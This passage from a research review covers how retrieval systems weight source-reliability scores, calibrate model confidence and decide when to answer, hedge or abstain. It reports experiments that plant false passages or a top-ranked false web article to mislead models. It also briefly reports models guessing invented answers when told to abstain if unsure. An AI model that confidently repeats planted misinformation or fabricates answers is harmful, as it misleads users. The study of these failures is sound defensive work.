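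The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy with perfect scores and with scores that GPT-3.5 assigned from its own knowledge. GPT-3.5 scored a genuine passage above a planted one about 80% of the time.

| Use of the scores | Natural Questions, perfect scores | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scores | TriviaQA, perfect scores | TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 16.0% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
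| Written in the prompt | 29.9% | 24.2% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Cut-off | 33.1% | 26.6% | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 36.9% | 30.7% | 64.4% | 62.2% |

(The researchers did not run a cut-off with perfect scores. It would leave exactly the four Wikipedia passages, so the table gives the model's accuracy with those four alone.)

On Natural Questions, CrAM with a planted passage did better than the model did with clean passages. Deng and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the test. The planted passages often named the right answer while denying it, for example by claiming that Einstein, not Roentgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, so the model could pick up the answer from them. After the researchers masked the right answers, CrAM scored 33.8% and 63.7%, about the same as simple deletion.

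The case for attention scaling therefore depends on how it performs with imperfect scores, when a cut-off may delete a good passage. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat the cut-off by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and two question sets. But those tests used the unmasked passages, so the leaked answers may explain part of that lead.

Without any documents, Llama 3 8B answered 55.7% of the trivia questions correctly, which is better than it did when the prompt included a planted passage and perfectly accurate reliability scores. For questions about familiar facts, retrieving misinformation can therefore be worse than retrieving nothing, even when the misinformation is labelled.

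### CrEst and ReliableRAG

CrEst, which scores documents by their similarity to one another, has a version for closed models and a version for open ones. In the closed-model (black-box) version, several embedding models each produce a set of scores. The system queries the language model once for each set, with the scores written into the prompt as labels, and keeps the answer most similar to the other answers. Five sets of scores therefore require five calls. The open-model (white-box) version averages the sets and changes the attention on each document:

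new attention = score × old attention × *C*

The constant *C* keeps the total attention unchanged.

Adila and colleagues found the black-box version more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and short-answer question set. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, accuracy was 59.7% without scores, 61.4% with changed attention and 64.3% with several labelled prompts. This comparison favours the black-box version, because choosing among several answers can raise accuracy by itself, and the tests had no control that drew several answers without labels. Even so, an operator without access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily lose accuracy.

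ReliableRAG, the 2026 successor that links high-scoring facts into chains, uses its scores to choose what the answering model reads. At each step it keeps only the *K* facts with the highest scores. The answering model then receives either the facts in the chains or the documents they came from. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, the facts alone take about 156 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 580 for ordinary RAG. Because the selection happens before the model answers, the answering model could be a closed model.

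### What wrong scores cost

All of these methods lose much of their benefit when the scores are wrong. Pan and colleagues compared the retriever's labels with ideal ones that marked the supporting passages high and everything else low. The ideal labels raised the 7-billion-parameter CAG model's average accuracy on three question sets from 46.6% to 61.0%. Ideal labels identify the passages with the answer, so good ratings of publishers would probably help less.

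Jiang and colleagues also tried labels and CrAM in their test with one planted document per question. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, where ordinary RAG scored 19.3%:

| Use of the scores | Perfect scores | Scores from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Label and cut-off | Not tested | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |

When a model produced the scores, CrAM went from better than plain labels to worse, trailing them in seven of nine combinations of three models and three question sets. This contradicts the original CrAM results, and the type of question may explain why. HotpotQA and the other two sets ask questions that need several documents. CrAM always reduces attention to the lowest-scoring passage to 0 in the selected heads, even if that passage is genuine, so it can hide a document the answer depends on, whereas a mistaken label leaves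 the passage readable.

### Which answer wins, or whether to answer at all

So far the scores have helped the model choose between passages. To make the model hedge or abstain, the scores must also show when even the best passage is unreliable. Relative scores don't show this because they depend on the other passages retrieved.

If two sources with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give different answers, CrAM rescales the scores to 1 and 0, just as it would 0.9 and 0.1. (If the two scores were equal, the formula would divide by zero.) CrEst's constant has a similar effect. Even without rescaling, scores of 0.2 and 0.1 would divide the attention exactly as 0.8 and 0.4 would, because *C* cancels any common factor.

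Yet the two cases call for different responses. The following calculation assumes that the scores are true probabilities, that the sources are independent, and that two wrong sources never give the same answer. With scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the probability that only the first source is right is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, that only the second is right is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and that both are wrong is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. When the sources disagree, the higher-scored source is therefore right only 18% of the time (0.18 / 0.98). With scores of 0.8 and 0.4, it would be right 71% of the time (0.48 / 0.68).

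| Method | What happens to scores of 0.2 and 0.1 | Does the low level survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.5 | Both passages disappear | Yes |
| Score in the prompt | The model reads "0.2" and "0.1" | Yes, as text |
| CAG | A low source rating keeps each label at "low" | Yes, as text |
| CrAM | They become 1 and 0 | No |
| CrEst, attention version | Total attention on the documents stays the same | No |
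| ReliableRAG | The *K* best facts go forward, however poor | No |
| RA-RAG | The less bad source wins the vote | No |

RA-RAG comes close to having a floor, a minimum score that does not depend on the other passages. If these were the only two sources in the database, its formula would give them weights of 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 and 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8. A negative weight should count against an answer, but the system picks the highest total, so the answer with −0.6 wins. The system replies "I don't know" when the documents are missing or do not support an answer, never because a source's reliability is low. Rejecting negative totals would help in this case, but with ten sources the same scores would give weights of 1 and 0, so the floor would change with the number of sources.

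A fixed label such as "high" also needs to mean the same thing for every set of documents. For CAG's training data, Pan and colleagues allowed labels that divide the documents into three equal groups. With such labels, a third of the documents are rated "high" even if all of them are poor.

Even an absolute cut-off for reliability scores doesn't make the model abstain. When the cut-off removes every passage, the model still receives the question and can answer from memory. Deng and colleagues instructed the model to rely on the given information or its "internal knowledge" and to output only an answer. Accuracy gains under such instructions can't show whether low scores would have made the model more cautious.

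### Experiments that change only the label

A direct test would change only a passage's stated reliability and record whether the model answers, hedges or abstains. A limited search found no such experiment, although some may exist. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave models multiple-choice questions and told them that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. They described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time and provided no passage. They used 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages, and turned off optional step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often a model switched to the named wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without the claim about the source.

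| Model | 20% source | 50% source | 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The stated reliability clearly affected which answer Claude and Gemma chose, but had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Switching to the source's answer could be reasonable, because the four models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly without the claim, and a source that really was right 90% of the time would often be more accurate. Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend, since it followed the 20% source as often as the 90% one. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers counted both refusals and unreadable replies as invalid, so the experiment can't show whether a low reliability figure made any model more likely to abstain.

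A label can also change how a model rates a text without changing how the model responds to it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes a test that showed models the same proposed answer under different stated authors. Models rated its reliability about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said that they had written it themselves. But they corrected every wrong answer regardless of the stated author, so the test could not reveal any effect of the label on correction.

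Schuster and colleagues ran the closest test of abstention and found that naming the types of source had little effect on whether most models answered. Their prompts gave no reliability scores, so a clear warning such as "correct 10% of the time" might have more effect.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) has suitable wording for forecasts, which describes a source's past reports as accurate 95% or 55% of the time. The experiment could put the same sentence above the ice blog, include no other passage, and explicitly allow the model to abstain. With only one passage, the score cannot help the model choose between sources, so any change in how often it answers would come from the score's absolute level. Without such evidence, an operator who wants low scores to stop an answer should enforce the minimum score in software rather than rely on the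 model to act on a label.

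## Why model confidence does not establish accuracy

When a model answers from retrieved passages, its confidence mostly reflects how clearly the passages point to an answer, and a false passage can be as clear as a true one. Confidence does help to identify wrong answers in some settings. But if an operator who has no reliability scores uses confidence instead, so that the system answers when it is high and hedges or abstains when it is low, the system may still give false answers without hedging.

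### Three kinds of confidence

Stated confidence, the percentage a model gives when asked, takes only a few extra words, works with closed models and is easy for users to read.

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the highest as the model's confidence. It can also use the margin between the top two, or the entropy, which rises as the probability is spread more evenly across the options. For a written answer, engineers can average the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Users of many closed models cannot see these probabilities.

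A system can measure agreement among repeated answers without access to the model's internals, but this takes several times as much computation. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the answers match. If nine of ten answers recommend cool water for a burn, the agreement is 90%. Semantic entropy, a common refinement, groups the answers by meaning and also uses their token probabilities.

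All three figures depend only on the model and the text in its input. None of them involves a check of the source's record.

### Calibration error and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

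ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) · |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A score below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

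Suppose a model answers ten questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. For AUROC, pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

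A model can do well on expected calibration error (ECE) and badly on area under the ROC curve (AUROC), or the reverse. If it is right half the time and always states 50%, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. If the same model instead states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is almost 0.5. An operator setting a confidence cut-off needs a high AUROC, while a user who takes "90%" literally needs a low ECE.

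### Sure of the passage, wrong about the fact

Suppose a model is 95% sure what a passage says, and such readings are correct 95% of the time, but the source is right on only 60% of claims of this kind. If the model reports what it reads, its answer is right about 57% of the time (0.95 × 0.60). Misreading a false passage can also produce a right answer by luck, which would add two percentage points on yes-or-no questions. The model's 95% confidence is calibrated for the reading but 38 points too high for the answer. Even a model that never misread anything would be right only 60% of the time.

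Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested this directly by changing the documents while keeping the questions the same. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. The questions and pages came from the TREC health misinformation tracks. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under five conditions, and the researchers took the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the confidence. These are the averages:

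| Documents in the input | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

When the models were given the correct page, their confidence was close to their accuracy and was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With the incorrect page, confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so no confidence cut-off would have reliably filtered out the errors. If the models were overconfident at every level, these figures imply an average confidence of about 88% with the incorrect page and at most 97% with the correct one. Confidence would then have fallen by at most nine percentage points, while accuracy fell by 49.

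A contradiction in the input lowered confidence only slightly. Adding the incorrect page after the correct one reduced average confidence by 4.8 points, and adding it before reduced it by 6 points. Yet reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of the answers, depending on the model.

### How extra passages affect stated confidence

The same pattern appears when models state their confidence in words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages per question and asked for an answer and a percentage confidence. Averaged over four sets of general-knowledge questions, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and the retriever. Without passages, the same models had an ECE of 0.538 to 0.682, so ordinary retrieval improved their calibration on average.

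To find out which passages did harm, the researchers added two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro for the test to one that had the right answer. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The three-passage figures are averages over the three possible positions of the correct passage.

| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| One correct, two on the topic but without an answer | 0.142 | 0.580 |
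| One correct, two unrelated | 0.163 | 0.549 |
| One correct, two contradicting it | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Average confidence stayed about the same when the two contradicting passages were present, although the answers became far less accurate. It rose when the extra passages were useless, even if they were unrelated to the question. When all the passages were false, the expected calibration error was 0.777. Since accuracy cannot fall below zero, the model's average stated confidence was probably at least 77.7%.

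The rankings were worst for yes-or-no questions, where two false passages have to support the same wrong answer. AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeated claims sway models, and it means copied misinformation can raise a model's confidence as well as change its answer.

### Falling back on memory

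Liu and colleagues propose three rules for what a model should do with such passages:

- If the passages contradict one another, the model should set them aside and answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them.
- If some passages are unrelated, the model should ignore them.
- If no passage contains an answer, the model should answer from memory.

The conflict rule assumes that source reliability is unknown. The researchers justify it by the lack of "a reliable mechanism to verify which external passage is correct". They concede that one of the conflicting passages may be right and that the model's memory may be outdated. They describe the rule as a way to improve calibration, not to find the right answer.

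In the paper's own example, the question is which planet Maggie's alien father comes from in an episode of *The Simpsons*. One passage gives the right answer, Rigel VII, and two false ones name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training on the rules, it detected the contradiction, disregarded the passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which none of them mentions, with 10% confidence. A wrong answer at 10% confidence is much better for a user than one at 80%, but the rule required the model to disregard input that contained the right answer.

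A system with reliability scores can discard less. In the earlier calculation, where the scores were 0.8 and 0.4, the higher-scored source was right 71% of the time when the two disagreed. Falling back on the model's memory in those cases would make sense only if it were right more often than that source.

The rules also do not prevent errors when the passages agree on a false answer. If exactly one passage contains an answer, the prompt requires the model to use it, so a system that retrieved only the ice blog would recommend ice.

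### Five conditions that assume a trustworthy document

Token probabilities and agreement among answers have the same weakness. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025), Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi set out five conditions, which they call axioms, for how measured uncertainty should change after retrieval:

| Condition | Answer after retrieval | The document | Uncertainty should |
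|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Unchanged | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Positively changed | Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old one | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Unchanged | Is unrelated | Stay about the same |

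For example, if a model gives Wembley as Manchester United's stadium, then changes its answer after receiving a document that names Old Trafford, its uncertainty should fall.

The conditions assume that the document is trustworthy and does not contradict itself. When that assumption is false, they can reward the wrong behaviour. If a model would have recommended cool water for a burn but switches to ice after reading the blog, the "positively changed" condition requires its uncertainty to fall, so a measure could meet the condition by showing greater confidence in a harmful answer.

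In their main experiments, Soudani and colleagues avoided this difficulty by checking answers against the answer key. They tested seven measures, some built on token probabilities and some only on agreement, with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. No measure met all five conditions. The most worrying cases were those where retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, which should raise uncertainty. With Llama 2, BM25 and the PopQA questions, all seven measures fell in these cases, six of them significantly. Semantic entropy dropped from 4.15 to 3.55, and one measure of disagreement among ten sampled answers dropped from 0.32 to 0.13.

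Irrelevant documents also lowered average uncertainty on these questions. The same disagreement measure fell from 0.52 to 0.32 for Llama 2 and from 0.48 to 0.05 for Mistral. Some of this drop may be harmless, because a model that replies ten times that the document doesn't contain the answer would also show little disagreement.

The researchers then corrected the measures by multiplying each uncertainty score by

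1.2 − (0.05 · *E* + 0.05 · *R*<sub>old</sub> + 0.90 · *R*<sub>new</sub>)

where *E* is how closely the answers before and after retrieval match, and the two *R* terms are how well the document supports the old and new answers. All three run from 0 to 1. With a fact-checking model supplying the support scores, the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA rose from 0.638 to 0.725.

The correction works because the documents in these tests were mostly right. If a model switches from cool water to ice because of the blog, *R*<sub>new</sub> = 1 and the other terms are 0, so the formula multiplies its uncertainty by 0.3 and makes the wrong answer look more certain. If a model reads the blog but still answers cool water, *E* = 1 and there is no support, so the formula multiplies its uncertainty by 1.15 and makes the correct answer look less certain.

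### Unrelated documents and partial evidence

The effect of unrelated text varies greatly between models. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models medical multiple-choice questions with an explanation of the right answer, with documents from other questions, or with both. They took the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. These are the averages for Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, on questions with four options and with any documents placed first:

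| Documents | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Explanation of the right answer | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Three unrelated documents | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Three documents about other questions raised Phi-3.5's confidence in wrong answers by 29 points. This suggests that Phi-3.5 cannot tell whether a document is relevant, although Ozaki and colleagues name it as one of the models that can. Llama 2 70B's confidence in right answers changed more sensibly, rising from 0.42 to 0.54 with the explanation and staying at 0.41 with unrelated documents. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence stayed at about 0.28 regardless of the documents provided, close to the 0.25 of a random guess. An operator therefore cannot apply one model's confidence cut-off to another.

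True but incomplete evidence may also raise confidence in a wrong answer. Some questions take several steps, such as finding a film's director, then the director's home town, then the river that runs through it. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieved passages for 160 three-step questions and added up to three confirmed facts. The measure of confident error works like an AUROC for wrong answers, so a score above 0.5 means that confidence is higher where the answer is worse. The score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three.

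Lathkar argues that a single confirmed step commits the model to filling in the others from memory. That would matter for systems that search in stages, because they often find one fact before the rest. But a rise of 0.043 is small for 160 questions, and the tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the other scores. The experiment also inferred confidence from hedging phrases and the density of names. It counted an answer as poor if another retrieval system did better on the question, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer was wrong. The finding justifies a larger test before anyone redesigns a system.

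### One false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether AI agents that find a surprising claim look for a second source, as a cautious reader might, when nothing prevents them. They used GPT-5 to generate four small webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites about invented laws, companies and events. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, leaving 587. For each question, an agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds before giving an answer and its confidence as a percentage. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results and changed nothing else.

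One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. A false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up study and calls $2.5 million a common mistake. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

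| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy collapsed. They also barely searched more when the false article was present, although the prompt had told them to be sceptical and to compare sources. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without the article and 6.61 with it. Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly with or without the article.

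People who used the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The comparison favours them somewhat. It covered only 50 questions from one of the four webs, and the researchers told participants that everything in that web was invented. Participants also saw each question both with and without the article, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time. Shah and Ozgur use the result only to show that careful readers can solve the questions, which it does.

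The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the size of its drop is weak evidence about current systems. Later models may well do better, given that GPT-6 Sol followed sources' track records perfectly in the scenarios described earlier. Still, the experiment shows that access to plenty of correct evidence is not enough when an agent is so confident after reading the first result that it sees no reason to look for that evidence.

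### Where confidence ranks answers well

A model's confidence is more useful on subjects it knows. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a system could save effort by retrieving documents only when the model is unsure. The study measured Qwen 2.5 32B's confidence on medical questions before retrieval, using the margin between its top two options.

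| Questions | Accuracy without retrieval | AUROC of confidence | Change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.781 | +2.4 points |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 0.891 | −1.4 points |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 0.506 | +11.2 points |

On the first two sets, a confidence cut-off would have caught many of the errors. On the specialist questions, where the model most needed documents, confidence did not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. Stated confidence, entropy and agreement among five answers did no better in a smaller test, with AUROC between 0.39 and 0.52.

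Luck explains part of this failure. The specialist questions have ten options, so guessing alone gets 10% right. If the model guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, an accuracy of 14.8% would mean that it could answer about 5% of the questions and that nearly two-thirds of its right answers were lucky guesses. No measure of confidence can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that perfectly separated guesses from other answers would reach an AUROC of only about 0.68.

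The newer models in the study answered between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions correctly, so luck does not explain the poor AUROC of their stated confidence, which ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.61 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. On the licensing exam, three of the five had an AUROC above 0.8, but Kimi K2.6 had 0.46 despite answering 91% of the questions correctly. The exam figures are rough because some models made very few errors; Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, got only 11 of its 200 questions wrong.

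After retrieval, confidence can still rank answers well if the documents are good, as it did in Han and colleagues' test with correct pages (0.813). *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but weaker relationship for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. Accuracy generally rose with average token probability, but ECE was 0.318 and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. A system can therefore treat low confidence as one warning alongside signals about the documents, but high confidence is not a reason to skip the other checks.

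### What calibration training gains

Training can bring confidence closer to accuracy. To teach models the three rules, Liu and colleagues had each model answer HotpotQA questions several times, using a mixture of good and bad passages. For training, they kept about 2,000 responses in which the model judged the passages correctly, applied the rules, and gave a confidence near 100% for a right answer or near 0% for a wrong one. Across four models and four question sets, training lowered average ECE from 0.405 to 0.296. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered it to 0.350, about half as large a reduction.

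The results for Llama 3.1 8B were even better with passages from an ordinary retriever. Its ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.193, and its AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.812. In the tests with mixed passages, however, its accuracy fell by about 5 points as its calibration improved, while the other three models' accuracy rose by between 1 and 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. An answer with confidence *c* earns

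reward = (2*y* − 1) − 0.5 · (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −1.405, while the same answer at 30% earns −1.045. A right answer earns 0.995 at 90% and 0.755 at 30%. The method has a separate reward for abstaining, which depends on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. Across two models and three question sets, it cut average ECE by 30.8%. A cut of that size would take the 0.318 above down to 0.22, which is still a gap of 22 points between confidence and accuracy.

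Both methods adjust confidence to the mixture of good and bad documents used in training. If a model reads correctly 95% of the time and trains on sources that are right on 60% of claims, it should learn to state about 57% confidence. If an operator then connects it to sources that are right 90% of the time, its answers will be right about 86% of the time and its stated confidence will be far too low. With sources that are right 20% of the time, its accuracy will be about 19% and the same 57% will be far too high. The model reads equally well in all three cases, so determining its accuracy requires information about the sources.

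## The rule for answering, hedging or abstaining

Whether a system's estimated chance of being right is high enough to answer depends on how harmful an error would be.

### The threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining is worth 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average

*p* − *c* · (1 − *p*)

This is above 0, so answering beats abstaining, when

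*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good (*c* = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If an error does 9 times as much harm, the system's chance of being right must exceed 90%, and if it does 99 times as much, 99%. The system that got 80 of 100 questions right gained points on film trivia, where the threshold is 50%, but lost points on medicines, where the threshold is 90%.

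Engineers call this Chow's rule, after the researcher who worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's version assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty *d* to a rejection, and accepts an answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − *d*. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows how to convert between the two versions. In the notation used here, *d* = 1/(1 + *c*), so an error penalty of *c* = 9 corresponds to a rejection penalty of *d* = 0.1.

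To apply the rule, a system only needs to know whether the chance that its answer is correct is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed the threshold of 0.8. A rough reliability score is therefore enough for many questions, and precision matters only near the threshold.

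Abstaining can do harm. Someone with a fresh burn who gets no answer may resort to a bad remedy such as butter. If abstaining loses *a* points, the threshold for answering falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*), which for *c* = 9 and *a* = 1 is 80% instead of 90%.

### Room for a hedge

A hedged answer does less good than a plain one when it is right, because some readers won't act on it, and less harm when it is wrong, for the same reason. Suppose it is worth 0.6 points if right and costs 0.3*c* if wrong. On average it earns

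0.6 · *p* − 0.3 · *c* · (1 − *p*)

Hedging beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means *p* > *c*/(2 + *c*). A plain answer beats hedging when the expected points it adds, 0.4*p*, exceed the expected penalty it adds, 0.7*c*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 7*c*/(4 + 7*c*).

| Cost of an error | Abstain below | Hedge between | Answer plainly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% and 64% | 64% |
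| 9 | 82% | 82% and 94% | 94% |
| 99 | 98.0% | 98.0% and 99.4% | 99.4% |

Hedging raises coverage because, at *c* = 9, the system can give at least a hedged answer when its confidence is 82% or higher, instead of 90%. It also raises the confidence required for a plain answer.

If a model reads a source correctly 95% of the time and the source is right 60% of the time, the model's answer has a 57% chance of being right, which is odds of about 1.33 to 1 (0.57/0.43). A plain answer is then best if *c* is below about 0.76 (the odds divided by 1.75), hedging if *c* is between about 0.76 and 2.65 (twice the odds), and abstaining if *c* is higher.

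The values 0.6 and 0.3 are assumptions, and a hedge is useful only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Here it removes 70% of the harm and 40% of the benefit. If it removed 40% of each, a hedged answer would always be worth 0.6 times as much as a plain one, and either answering plainly or abstaining would be better. Whether the rule should include hedging therefore depends on how readers respond to hedged answers.

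### Where the reliability score enters

A reliability score affects the decision by changing *p*. The table keeps the same 95% accuracy in reading and uses the thresholds above.

| Source is right on | Chance the answer is right | *c* = 1 | *c* = 9 | *c* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of claims | 57% | Hedge | Abstain | Abstain |
| 90% of claims | 86% | Answer | Hedge | Abstain |
| 100% of claims | 95% | Answer | Answer | Abstain |

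In the last column, even a perfect source isn't enough, because misreadings alone keep the chance of a correct answer below 98%. When errors are that serious, the operator has to reduce misreadings, add sources or send the question to a person.

Adding sources helps if they are independent. Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at first, and each source is right 60% of the time. Every source that gives the same answer multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Two agreeing sources bring the chance that the answer is right to 69%, and it takes six to pass 90%, assuming none are misread. If the six sources are copies of one article, the chance stays at 60%.

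*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Overestimating the chance of being correct can also do more harm than underestimating it. At *c* = 9, a system that estimates a true 57% chance as 95% will answer and lose 3.3 points on average, while one that estimates a true 95% chance as 57% will abstain and miss an average gain of 0.5 points. When wrong answers carry a large penalty, an operator who is unsure of a source's score should therefore round it down.

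### Why models guess

Most tests of language models set *c* to 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models invent answers. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

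"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is training it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the work, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with search, because some questions have no available answer. Models can still abstain on those questions instead of inventing answers.

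Their remedy is to state a threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which is the rule above solved for *c*. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as a 2. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

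Penalising errors gives a model an incentive to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this doesn't ensure the model's confidence matches its true chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident because of a misleading passage will still answer under a 90% threshold.

### Stating the threshold or enforcing it

Models also apply a stated threshold poorly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, without providing documents. With a 75% threshold in the prompt, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, so the wording affected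 abstention far more than the threshold did.

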